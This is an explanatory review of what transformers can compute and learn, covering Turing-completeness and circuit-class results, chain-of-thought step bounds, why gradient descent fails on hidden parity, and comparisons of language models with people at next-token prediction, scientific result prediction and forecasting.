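A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite set of rules and a head that moves along an unlimited tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. No known computer can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot, and a system that can imitate every Turing machine is called Turing-complete. Pérez and colleagues were the first to prove that transformers are Turing-complete if they are allowed unlimited steps.

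Kolaitis and Sengupta outline how such proofs work. The network has no tape, so each new token logs the Turing machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the network adds up all past moves to get the head's position, then attends to the token from the last time the head was there and reads the symbol the machine wrote. Each token simulates one step of the machine. The proofs set the weights by hand, so they don't show that training would find them.

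Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a network that writes t tokens before it answers can do whatever a Turing machine does in t steps. It can't do more than such a machine could do in roughly t² + n² steps, where n is the length of the input. The table combines their results with those of Li and colleagues, for networks with a fixed number of layers and precision proportional to log n bits.

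| Steps written for an input of length n | Example for n = 1,000 | What the network can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only tasks in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | 10 | Still only tasks in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | 1,000 | At least everything that a device with a fixed amount of memory can, including the cup puzzle |
| Up to any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the tasks in P |
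| Unlimited | No limit | Everything that a Turing machine can |

The cup puzzle needs only a fixed amount of memory because five cups have just 120 possible arrangements. A network can write down the current arrangement after each item on the list, so a list of n items takes n steps. Merrill and Sabharwal give a method that takes about n² steps to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph with one-way links.

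Log n steps add nothing because a shallow circuit can check every chain of tokens they could produce. Ten yes-or-no tokens, for example, can form only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different chains, and the circuit can check all of them side by side and pick out the one the network would have written. A thousand such tokens could form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chains, too many for any circuit of reasonable size to check. Ten steps still help a real network with few layers, as the chain of eight links shows, but a somewhat deeper network could do the same work in one pass.

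Li and colleagues also proved that a network writing T tokens can reproduce any circuit with T gates, whatever its depth, by computing one gate per token. This result assumes a separate network for each input length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's result for P uses one network for all lengths.

### How the assumptions change the answer

What a transformer can compute depends most on how precise its numbers are assumed to be. If a weight may have infinitely many digits, it can store answers that no computer could work out. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a theoretical network with such a weight, based on Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually stops. The network decides whether the share of ones in a string of zeros and ones is below this constant, which no algorithm can do for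 every string. Nobody can build a network with infinite precision, so this result is a reason to distrust the assumption rather than a finding about real models.

At the other extreme, the network stores each number in a fixed number of bits, however long the text is. Li and colleagues proved that one pass is then limited to AC0, so no single network can tell whether most of the bits in a row are ones for rows of every length. Low precision is much less limiting when the network may write out intermediate steps. With enough steps, and vectors whose length grows with log n, the same networks can do everything in P.

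This also explains the conflicting claims about Turing-completeness. Merrill and Sabharwal concluded in 2022 that transformers "are not Turing-complete in practice". Their proof explicitly excludes transformers that read their own earlier output, as nearly all transformers in use now do.

Many of the positive proofs rely on "hard" attention, which considers only the most relevant token or tokens. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) does not use it, but the paper's network may need exponentially more steps than the machine it imitates. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) avoids this slowdown by letting the number of layers and the length of the vectors grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. By the paper's calculations, the 16-bit numbers common in practice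 would be precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

No real network can read a text that long, and its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, limits its working memory. A network with a finite window isn't strictly Turing-complete, but neither is a laptop with a finite disk. Brösamle and Eckstein show that a network can do more with a given window if it periodically writes a summary and continues from the summary alone. The size of the window then only has to be proportional to the memory a task needs, however many steps the task takes. A calculation with a billion steps that never needs more than 10,000 symbols of memory would fit in a window of some tens of thousands of tokens, if the constants in the proof are small.

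### Are these limits at human level?

The number of successive steps limits what a transformer can compute in a single pass, and the same would be true of any machine with the same structure. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. They call this the parallelism tradeoff, since parallel computation also makes it feasible to train such large networks.

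These definitions don't refer to human ability, and a single pass can fall well below it on one task and well above it on another. A patient child with a pencil can follow a chain of 10,000 links, which may be too long for a given network to follow in one pass. The same kind of network could in principle find the median of a thousand numbers in one pass, which nobody can do at a glance. The pencil gives the child an advantage over the network because it allows written steps. Without one, most people would lose track of the chain long before the end.

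GPT-style networks that can write out intermediate steps can, in theory, compute anything computable. If a computer could simulate a human brain, as many scientists assume, then some GPT-style network with a long enough chain of thought and enough memory could do whatever a person does. Another could do what a person with a far better memory would do, so the theory sets no limit at the level of human ability.

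The proofs that transformers are Turing-complete fully answer the claim that the architecture makes superhuman ability impossible, but they support little else. Many very simple systems are also Turing-complete, and nobody expects them to do research. The proofs don't show how large the network would have to be or how long it would take.

Transformers that write out their steps still have some limits, but ordinary computers have the same ones. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, note that unless P = NP, no chain of thought whose length is a fixed power of n can solve every case of an NP-hard problem, such as finding values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. People working with pencil and paper presumably face the same limit, though they, like a network, can still solve many individual cases.

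### When the chain becomes too long

A task may be possible in theory but need too many steps to be practical. In the table, n³ steps falls within P, but for an input of 1,000 tokens that means a billion tokens of reasoning. At 100 tokens per second, a single chain would take nearly four months, and errors would build up along the way. Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a large network for a polynomial number of steps is probably intractable in practice.

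A better method may need fewer steps, so researchers have looked for the smallest number that any method could use. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved that a network with hard attention needs at least a number of steps proportional to the input length to find the median of a list, the middle digit of a product, or the parity of a row of bits (whether the number of ones is even). They proved this by fixing part of the input so that every attention head attends to the fixed part and misses most of the rest. Too few written steps can't make up for what the heads miss. For multiplying two N-digit numbers, the usual school method takes about N² steps. Amiri and colleagues found one that takes about N log N, which is close to the minimum.

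These bounds assume hard attention and worst-case inputs. Multiplication and the median are both in TC0, so a network with ordinary attention could in principle compute them without writing any intermediate steps. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether ordinary attention allows much shorter chains that a network could also learn in practice.

Tomlinson and colleagues instead assume that only a small, fixed amount of information can pass from the earlier part of a text to the later part each time the network produces a token. In their model, following a chain of k links takes at most k steps, however many other links the text contains. Finding out whether any path connects two points takes a number of steps at least proportional to the number of links, because the network has to search. In their experiments, GPT-5.2 solved such problems almost perfectly for graphs of up to 101 points, and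 the length of its reasoning grew roughly in line with the size of the graph. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy fell to chance. The assumption is only a plausible guess about how transformers work. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared it with six rival theories, and none of the seven fully matched what trained networks can do.

If the bound is right, a network searching a graph with a million links would have to write roughly a million tokens. Each new token attends to all the earlier ones, including the list of links, which makes at least 1.5 trillion comparisons for every attention head in every layer. An ordinary search program would need a few million operations, and a person who checked one link per second, day and night, would need eleven and a half days. Written reasoning is therefore a very inefficient way to search a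 large graph, and a model that can run the search program would do better to use it. But a network can be thousands of times less efficient than a good program and still finish long before a person does.

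## What does gradient descent fail to learn?

A network may be able to represent a function and still never learn it. The two-layer network that Bai and colleagues studied can multiply four-digit numbers with the right weights, but ordinary training didn't find those weights. Theorists understand this kind of failure best in a simpler task called hidden parity.

Someone picks a secret set of positions in a row of 50 bits. Each training example is a random row labeled with whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. The learner must then predict the label for new rows.

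There are 2⁵⁰ possible sets, about 1.1 quadrillion, but a few dozen examples are enough to identify the right one. A wrong set gives the right answer for exactly half of all rows, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 60 examples, the chance that any wrong set still fits them all is less than one in a thousand.

A method called elimination finds the right set without trying every possible set. Suppose there are only three bits, and let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for a position in the secret set and 0 for any other. If the answer for the row 110 is "odd", then s₁ + s₂ is odd. If the answer for 011 is also "odd", then s₂ + s₃ is odd, and if the answer for 111 is "even", then s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is even. The first and third sums add up to an odd number. Since s₁ and s₂ each appear twice in that total, they can't be what makes it odd, so s₃ must be 1. Adding the second and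 third sums likewise gives s₁ = 1, and then s₂ must be 0. A computer can do this for 50 bits in a fraction of a second. Slightly more examples than bits are enough, according to *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018).

### Why the gradient barely depends on the answer

Gradient descent works when small changes to the weights lower the loss, but with hidden parity, almost no small changes do. A guess that includes only 24 of the 25 secret positions is right for exactly half of all rows, the same as tossing a coin. In Yudkowsky's hash function example, too, a nearly right guess does no better than a completely wrong one.

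Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this into a bound:

average over h of ‖∇F_h(w) − ∇F̄(w)‖² ≤ G(w)² / |H|

Here h is one candidate rule, such as the parity of a particular set of positions, and |H| is the number of candidates. F_h(w) is the loss that a network with weights w would have if h were the true rule. Its gradient, ∇F_h(w), is the rate at which that loss changes with each weight, and ∇F̄(w) is the average gradient over all the candidates. The left side measures how much the gradient depends on which rule is true. G(w) is an upper bound on how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its weights. The inequality holds when no two candidates are correlated, which is true of different parities.

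A short calculation shows why the number of candidates matters. Let h(x) be the true rule's answer for the row x, written as +1 or −1, let p(x) be the network's output, and let g(x) be the rate at which that output changes with one of the weights. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope for that weight is the average of (p(x) − h(x)) g(x) over all rows. The true rule affects this slope only through the average of h(x) g(x), which measures how strongly the rule correlates with g. Uncorrelated rules behave like perpendicular directions in space, so by a version of Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of g's correlations with all of them add up to at most the average of g(x)². With 2⁵⁰ such rules, the average squared correlation is at most 2⁻⁵⁰ times the average of g(x)².

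For 50 bits, the gradient therefore typically differs from the average gradient by at most G(w)/2²⁵, about one part in 34 million. A training program estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, with a random error that can be around G(w) divided by the square root of the batch size. The batch would need something like 2⁵⁰ examples before the difference stood out from the error, while elimination needs only about 60 examples to find the answer.

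The bound holds for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network does not help. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer wide enough to represent any parity. Its accuracy fell as the rows got longer, and at around 30 bits it did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training. Training failed because the gradient contained too little information about the secret set. They found no sign that the network had got stuck in a local optimum, as Bai and colleagues' network had.

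The difficulty depends heavily on the number of secret positions. If only three of the 50 positions count, there are 19,600 candidate sets, and gradient descent can find the right one. If 25 count, there are about 126 trillion. Abbe and Sandon proved that gradient descent with a little noise can learn random parities efficiently only if the number of secret positions stays fixed as the rows get longer.

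They also trained a network on pictures of 169 squares, each black or white at random, to tell whether the number of black squares was odd or even. The network fitted its 1,000 training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. Elimination would have needed only slightly more than 169 pictures.

Abbe and Sandon don't expect the same trouble with ordinary pictures and sounds. What a photograph shows correlates with whether the scene is outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left corner is sky blue. A network with random weights is likely to respond a little to that corner, which gives gradient descent somewhere to start. Text probably provides similar starting points for much of what a GPT-style network learns, since even a rough idea of the topic improves the guess at the next word.

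### A starting network that can learn parity

Two years later, the same two researchers showed in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) that the barrier does not apply to every kind of gradient training. Stochastic gradient descent updates the weights after a small batch of examples, or even a single one, instead of averaging over all of them. They proved that with one example per update and a specially built starting network, this method can learn anything that any algorithm can learn in polynomial time, including hidden parity. The builder of the starting network doesn't need to know the secret set, and the result holds even with a modest amount of noise in the gradients.

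The starting weights make the network work like a computer that runs a learning algorithm while it trains. This is possible because a single example provides one complete equation of the kind that elimination uses. Averaged over many examples, the equations blur together, and only the tiny correlations remain. The paper's lower bound for the error reflects this difference:

error ≥ 1/2 − (J/σ) × (1/m + C)^(1/4)

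Here m is the batch size, σ is the amount of noise in the gradients, and J is the sum of the sizes of the gradients the network would get if trained on random answers. C is the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen candidates, which is 2⁻⁵⁰ for hidden parity with 50 bits. Suppose J/σ is 100. With an enormous batch, the formula gives an error of at least 48%, hardly better than guessing. With a batch of one, the term in brackets is at least 1, so the formula no longer limits how low the error can be.

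Nobody would train a network this way in practice, since anyone who can build elimination into the starting weights could just run elimination. But the result refutes the broad claim that gradient descent can't learn such functions. The barrier applies to ordinary random starting points and averaged, noisy gradients. Even for random starting points, Abbe and Sandon only conjecture that training must fail when no noise is added. Later stages of training start from a pretrained network that already has many skills, not from random weights, and neither theorem settles what training can achieve from there.

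### Why transformers favour insensitive functions

Transformers have trouble learning parity even when every position counts and there is no secret set to find, though the architecture can compute it. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that one layer is too few, but it also constructs a four-layer transformer with ordinary attention that computes the parity of rows of any length.

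One explanation of why training misses such solutions is based on sensitivity, the number of bits in a given row that would each change the function's output if flipped alone. For the parity of 101 bits, the sensitivity is always 101. For majority, which tests whether most of the bits are ones, a single flip can change the output only when the numbers of ones and zeros differ by one, and the average sensitivity for 101 bits is about 8.

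Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin showed in 2024, as Altabaa and colleagues summarise their result, that a transformer computing a sensitive function is also sensitive to changes in its weights. Each bit in a long input gets only a small share of the attention, yet for parity, flipping any bit must reverse the answer. This requires precise weights, so good solutions lie in narrow, isolated regions of low loss, which gradient descent is unlikely to find.

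In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) studied the functions that transformers compute with random weights, before any training. They proved that if the rows are long enough, such a transformer almost surely has many rows for which few or no single flips change its output. Parity has no such rows, so the weights that compute it have measure zero among all possible weights, much as a line has no area within a square, and randomly chosen weights practically never compute it. In experiments, the preference for insensitive functions persisted after training.

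The theorem also covers some functions with low average sensitivity. A function that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1, but it has no insensitive rows either, because flipping that bit always changes the output. Majority, which transformers learned reliably, has a vast number of insensitive rows.

This result reveals less about real networks than it first seems to. It requires one transformer to handle rows of every length, with the same minimum confidence at each length. Practical transformers add a small constant when rescaling each vector, to avoid dividing by zero. Kövér and colleagues show that with this constant, no transformer meets their standard for any function except those whose output never changes. Their theorem also rules out the parity of two fixed positions, which Altabaa and colleagues' small transformers did learn, in some cases well enough for rows of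 256 bits. Training also moves the weights, so it could bring them very close to a set of measure zero even if they never start in it. The theorem explains why transformers begin with a strong bias toward insensitive functions, but it doesn't establish how far training can overcome that bias.

### Seven theories and 19 tasks

Altabaa and colleagues tested how well such theories predict what happens in practice. They took seven theories and 19 tasks, and determined whether each theory predicts that a task is easy or hard for a transformer in a single forward pass. Six of the theories are about expressivity and one, sensitivity, is about learning. The tasks include majority, parity, looking up a given position, adding binary numbers, matching brackets, following a chain of look-ups and finding paths in graphs.

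They ran three experiments:

- **Small networks.** A transformer with four layers learned one task at a time, from between 256 and 65,536 examples of a single length. The lengths ranged from 8 to 256, and each version ran five times from different starting weights. A task counted as easy if at least one run reached 90% at the greatest length, on a scale where guessing scores zero.
- **Longer inputs.** Networks trained on inputs of up to 32 bits or symbols then had to handle inputs of up to 256, eight times as long. Altabaa and colleagues tried three network sizes and nine ways of encoding the position of a token, and they counted the best combination.
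- **Pretrained models.** Five commercial and open models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, received a description of each task and three solved examples. They had to answer with reasoning switched off.

The table shows how many predictions matched the results. Its last row gives the score of someone who simply called every task hard.

| Theory | Main idea | Small networks (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Pretrained models (17 tasks) |
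|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Attention picks one token, and the network can't count in cycles | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | Circuits of fixed depth without threshold gates | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | Circuits of fixed depth with threshold gates | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | Programs that count earlier tokens | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | Many machines exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds | 10 | 8 | 4 |
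| BAPO | Little information passes from earlier to later text | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | Functions are hard if most flips change the output | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Calling every task hard | None | 11 | 10 | 15 |

Sensitivity applies to only nine of the 17 tasks, so its low totals are misleading. For small networks, it was right about as often as most of the other theories. C-RASP did best overall, although it wrongly predicts that a transformer can't easily do a single look-up based on content. For pretrained models, every theory did worse than simply predicting that all the tasks are hard. Without reasoning, those models reliably managed only two tasks: checking whether a row consists entirely of ones, and checking whether a graph contains a particular link. They even failed at the majority task for long rows, though small transformers can learn it when trained on it.

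Predictions that a task would be hard held up better than predictions that it would be easy. In the first experiment, 34 of the 40 predictions of hardness across all seven theories were right, compared with 47 of the 83 predictions of ease. Part of the gap arises because more than half the tasks turned out to be hard, but the predictions of ease also had weaker grounds. Many proofs that a task is easy set the weights by hand, and training may never find those weights. Other theories predict that a task is easy only because they don't rule it out.

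A correct prediction can also rest on the wrong explanation. According to several theories, parity is hard because transformers can't represent it. But Altabaa and colleagues' small transformers failed to fit even their own training data. Each row had only eight bits, so there were 256 possible rows, and each appeared about 256 times in the largest training set of 65,536 examples. A table with 256 entries would have solved the task. The five runs got between 49.7% and 59.1% of a sample of their training examples right.

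The gradient-variance bound can't explain this either, since for eight bits it allows the gradient to vary by as much as a sixteenth of G(w). Altabaa and colleagues suspect that sensitivity is closest to the real cause. Their training runs lasted only 2,048 updates each, and longer runs or different settings might have done better. Still, the same number of updates was enough to learn majority at every input length up to 256.

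Transformers also seemed to have trouble learning other tasks. Accuracy at binary addition varied widely between training runs and rose with more data. The models could follow two look-ups in a row only on the shortest inputs and could never follow three, although a transformer can represent both computations.

The results changed sharply once a model could write out its reasoning. In a test reported in an appendix, GPT-5 with a medium amount of reasoning solved most of the same tasks, including parity, at every length up to 128. The exceptions were binary addition, matching brackets and one version of the look-up task that required combining three positions. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the trouble with brackets largely to the required answer format, a list of every symbol that could legally come next at each point.

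### How intermediate steps make parity learnable

GPT-5 could find the parity of a row of bits by going through it one bit at a time and keeping a running answer. Writing out the steps can also help during training, because training can then reward the network for getting part of the task right.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 with pictures of sloping lines. They trained a network to take several pictures at once and output whether the number of lines sloping one way was odd or even. When they trained it only on the final answers, it learned more slowly as they added pictures, and with enough pictures it made no progress in 20,000 updates. When they also trained it on which way each line sloped, it did far better with 2,500 updates.

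*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a hidden parity task with 16 secret positions among 30 bits. There are about 145 million ways to choose these positions. The training examples break the answer into a tree of small steps. Eight steps each give the parity of one pair of secret bits, four combine those results in pairs, two combine the results again, and the last gives the answer.

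Each step depends on only two earlier entries, and 30 bits contain just 435 pairs. A network that finds the right pair for a step immediately lowers its loss on that step, even if it gets other steps wrong, so learning a hidden parity becomes a series of easy searches.

A network trained like this still has to write the steps before it answers. Huang and colleagues removed this need by training the network in stages. In the first stage it was given every step. At each later stage they blanked out another level of the tree, so the network had to compute that level in its layers. The loss jumped each time and then quickly fell back to almost zero. After four stages, a four-layer network got every test answer right from the bits alone, in one forward pass.

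They also proved that the method works in general. For k secret positions, it needs log₂ k layers and the same number of stages, and the number of examples it needs grows only slightly faster than the square of the number of bits. Without intermediate steps, no gradient method that uses a polynomial number of examples and somewhat inexact gradients can do much better than guessing. Bai and colleagues had removed the written steps from multiplication in a similar way, but did not prove that their method must succeed.

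The proof makes strong assumptions. It uses a simplified transformer with a built-in function for combining two bits. Fixed gates assign each level of the tree to its own layer, and a special mask lets each step attend only to lower levels. More importantly, whoever wrote the training examples had to know the secret set, so the method can transfer a known procedure into a network's layers but doesn't discover one.

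Intermediate steps can also reduce the number of examples a learner needs. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) compares learners that see a whole chain of reasoning with learners that see only the final answer. The number of examples needed doesn't grow with the chain's length when learners see the whole chain, but when they see only the final answer, it may stay constant or grow as fast as the chain, depending on the kind of rule they have to find.

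Seeing the steps saves a learner more examples when a wrong method's steps differ more often from the right method's. Suppose a wrong method gives the wrong final answer for only 1% of questions. A learner who sees only answers needs about 100 examples to catch one of its mistakes. If the method also writes different steps for half of all questions, a learner who sees the steps will usually catch it within two examples. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) gives a general measure of this advantage: the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a wrong method matches the right one in both its steps and its answer. In this example the measure is 0.69, almost 70 times the value of about 0.01 for answers alone.

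This second benefit hardly matters for hidden parity, because sixty examples with final answers are already enough to determine the secret set. The difficulty is the computation needed to find it. In other subjects, examples may be scarcer than computation.

Training on intermediate steps can help even without a full chain of reasoning. In the October 2026 comparison, small transformers trained only on the final answer failed to learn whether a graph contained a particular link. They mostly succeeded once Altabaa and colleagues labelled every link in the list as a match or not. The researchers also moved the question to the front of the text, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

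### Multiplication and recall without written steps

To multiply without written steps, a network has to connect digits that are far apart, and Bai and colleagues conclude that training it with gradient descent to predict the next digit doesn't encourage this. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* instead attributes the difficulty to putting the digits in a single row, and describes even written steps as only a partial remedy because they keep that layout. But a model that learns from ordinary text has to take numbers as people write them.

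Combining two facts is a much simpler skill, but it causes similar trouble. Suppose a text gives the birth years of Ann, Bob and Cem, then says that Dee was born in the same year as Bob, Eli in the same year as Cem, and Fay in the same year as Ann. In what year was Dee born? *Physics of Language Models* (2026) used questions like this to test models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The models had to give the year at once, without first writing "Bob".

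None of the models reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing among three years. Only the transformers reached about 50%, and only when no other text surrounded the facts. Without surrounding text, every model scored at least 99% when the person's birth year was stated directly. According to the paper, questions with three links would probably need even larger training runs.

The models had not learned to chain the two look-ups. The number of layers has little to do with this failure, since two look-ups need very few. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier studies of the same failure, in which models could recall each fact on its own but couldn't combine the two. In some cases the model's earlier layers had correctly computed the intermediate fact, the equivalent of "Bob", but its later layers didn't use it.

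A model that is allowed to write "Dee was born in the same year as Bob" can split the question into two single look-ups, both of which it can do. But the ability to combine facts without writing out the intermediate step still matters. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model that can follow two links per written step could in principle reason twice as deeply in the same number of steps.

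### Do people escape these limits?

Hardly anyone could look at 60 rows of 50 random bits and see which positions matter. People who know Gaussian elimination can work out the answer on paper, because mathematicians found the method and wrote it down. It takes about 1,200 additions of one row to another, or 20 hours at a minute each.

A language model that has learned about elimination from its training text can apply it to examples in its prompt, step by step or by running a program, without any change to its weights. This is consistent with the theorems about gradients, which limit only what training can put into the weights from examples and answers alone.

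It's unclear whether the brain's way of learning would get around the bound, since neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain adjusts its connections. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that no learner, neural network or not, can efficiently find a hidden parity if it only has estimates of averages over many examples. A doctor or trader who relies on a general impression of past cases would presumably miss such a pattern too.

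Elimination is also easily disrupted by wrong answers. If one answer in ten is wrong, the chance that 50 examples are all correct is about half a percent, and a single wrong one can ruin the result. Abbe and Sandon point out that hidden parity with wrong answers can be hard for every algorithm when the rows are long, so neither people nor computers have a known general way to avoid the difficulty.

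People have an advantage over a network that learns only from final answers, because they can learn from a teacher who explains the steps and they pass on methods that took centuries to develop. GPT-style networks share this advantage for skills that people already understand, because much of that instruction is in their training text. When no one has mastered a skill, no one can write down the steps, so both people and models have to find them, for instance by learning from attempts that succeed.

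## How strongly does next-token training reward skills that people lack?

Next-token training can reward skills beyond human level, but it may reward some of them so little that a network never acquires them. How much a skill lowers the average loss depends on how often it helps and by how much. Small language models have been better than people at predicting text for years without becoming intelligent in any wider sense.

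### People against models at predicting text

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with models using an online game. Players saw the start of a random web text, guessed the next token, saw the right answer and then guessed again. Sixty people, some of whom worked at the authors' lab, made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020, got 56% (49% in the original write-up, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*). Even a model with 125 million weights beat every player. Practice helped little. Seven people guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

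Some of the gap may come from the tokens, since players had to guess odd fragments of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell whether it shrank because the fragments had confused players or because the filter had removed rare names, which models predict better than people do.

Accuracy takes only the top guess into account, while training scores all the probabilities. Researchers often express the loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.5 gives a perplexity of about 12, which is the uncertainty of a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. No person can give probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so a second game offered two candidates, one from the real text and one from a small model, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. An answer of 80% means that the player considers the first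 token four times as likely as the second. Because the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1, the probability h(y) that people give to the true token y follows from such ratios:

h(y) = 1 / Σ ( h(x) / h(y) )

The sum is over every token x in the vocabulary, and Shlegeris and colleagues estimated it from about ten sampled tokens per text. People did worse on this measure than every model tested, including one with only two layers.

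The evidence on perplexity is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. The perplexity estimate assumes that all players have the same probabilities in mind, the game allowed only 11 possible answers, and some players found the scoring hard to understand. Claude Shannon's 1950 estimate implies a human perplexity between 7 and 60 per token, which is better than the game suggests. The original write-up notes that Shannon's two subjects may have been more able or more practised than the game's players, and that later estimates agree better with the game.

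The contest may have been unfair to the human players. A commenter under the original write-up pointed out that when we call a Go program superhuman, we compare it with people who trained for years and were the best of a large population, but nobody has trained for years at guessing tokens. The brain may also predict language much better than a player can show by typing a conscious guess, while a model receives the text directly. These are good reasons not to conclude that models learn language better than people do, especially as people need far less text. They matter less to whether human ability is a ceiling for models, because a model with a more convenient interface still predicts text better. Shlegeris and colleagues think that some people could beat the smaller models with enough practice, but that even the best would very probably lose to much larger ones.

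Yet people wrote much better than the small models that beat them at next-token prediction. A writer needs only one sensible continuation, but a predictor needs the right probability for every possible one, including how likely this particular author is to write "big" rather than "large". Suppose that, on a text of 1,000 tokens, a small model's knowledge of writers' habits lowers its loss by 0.2 nats per token relative to a human reader's, or 200 nats in total. (A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms.) The reader can follow the argument, which the model can't, and this lowers the reader's loss by 3 nats on each of the 20 tokens that depend on it, or 60 nats in total. The model still comes out 140 nats ahead without understanding the argument.

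*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models' lead may come partly from how much general knowledge they can store, and that a good predictor may still plan poorly. So small models learned skills that people lack, but mostly skills that help a little on very many tokens.

### Predicting results before anyone knows them

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called BrainBench from 200 abstracts of recent neuroscience papers. They made a second version of each abstract with a substantially different result, for example by changing an increase in a brain region's activity to a decrease. The task was to pick the original. Luo and colleagues calculated each version's perplexity and counted the less surprising one as the model's choice. BrainBench therefore tests next-token prediction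 directly, without requiring the model to answer a question.

Fifteen models averaged 81.4% and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. When Luo and colleagues counted, for each question, only the answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise, the human score rose to 66.2%. Models with 7 billion weights did about as well as larger ones, and base models did better than versions trained for conversation.

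Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the papers, and a model trained from scratch on other neuroscience papers also beat the experts. Clumsy wording in the altered sentences doesn't explain the result either, because the models did much worse when they saw those sentences alone. The models were using the background and methods described elsewhere in the abstract.

It is less clear how the models used them. Questions that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the others, with an average correlation of 0.75, but the correlation between models and people was only 0.15. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text written backwards also did very well on BrainBench. The models seem to rely on regularities in how studies turn out, or in how neuroscientists report them, rather than reasoning from methods to results as an expert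 would.

People and models had more similar scores on a harder test, *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026). Its 405 questions cover experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025, and many require a number or an explanation instead of a choice between options. Models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 got between 14% and 26% right, compared with about 20% for human experts. The experts knew much better which of their answers to trust. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered unpredictable without doing the experiment, and about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the question.

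In BrainBench, by contrast, the models were more often right when they were more confident. Luo and colleagues measured confidence as the difference in perplexity between the two versions, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence in words. A model's probabilities may therefore contain information about its reliability that its stated confidence lacks, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to be sure.

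Newer models can also predict some results in their own field. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models could predict a machine-learning program's score after each of 288 proposed changes, such as averaging its predictions with those of a second model. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the proposals, and its predictions explained 49% of the variation in outcomes. Under a simple statistical model in the paper, choosing the proposal it ranked highest would yield about 70% (the square root of 0.49) of the gain from the best proposal. All five models underestimated large changes in score. The study compared the models only with each other, so it doesn't show whether human engineers would have done better.

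Models also seem to predict the direction of a change in people's behavior better than its size. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models play the participants in three foreign-policy experiments in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*. The simulated participants responded to the treatments in the same direction as real ones, but the size of the effect could be wrong.

### AI against expert forecasters

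Forecasting tournaments avoid one weakness of the token-guessing game, because the human competitors have practised for years and have excellent records. The forecasting site Metaculus holds regular contests between its professional forecasters and AI programs, or bots, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

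100 × ln( bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it ).

A point is therefore a hundredth of a nat, and the professionals' lead was 0.0026 nats per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points, roughly the lead they would get by giving the actual outcome a probability of 61% when the bots gave it 50%. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot.

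An AI has also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

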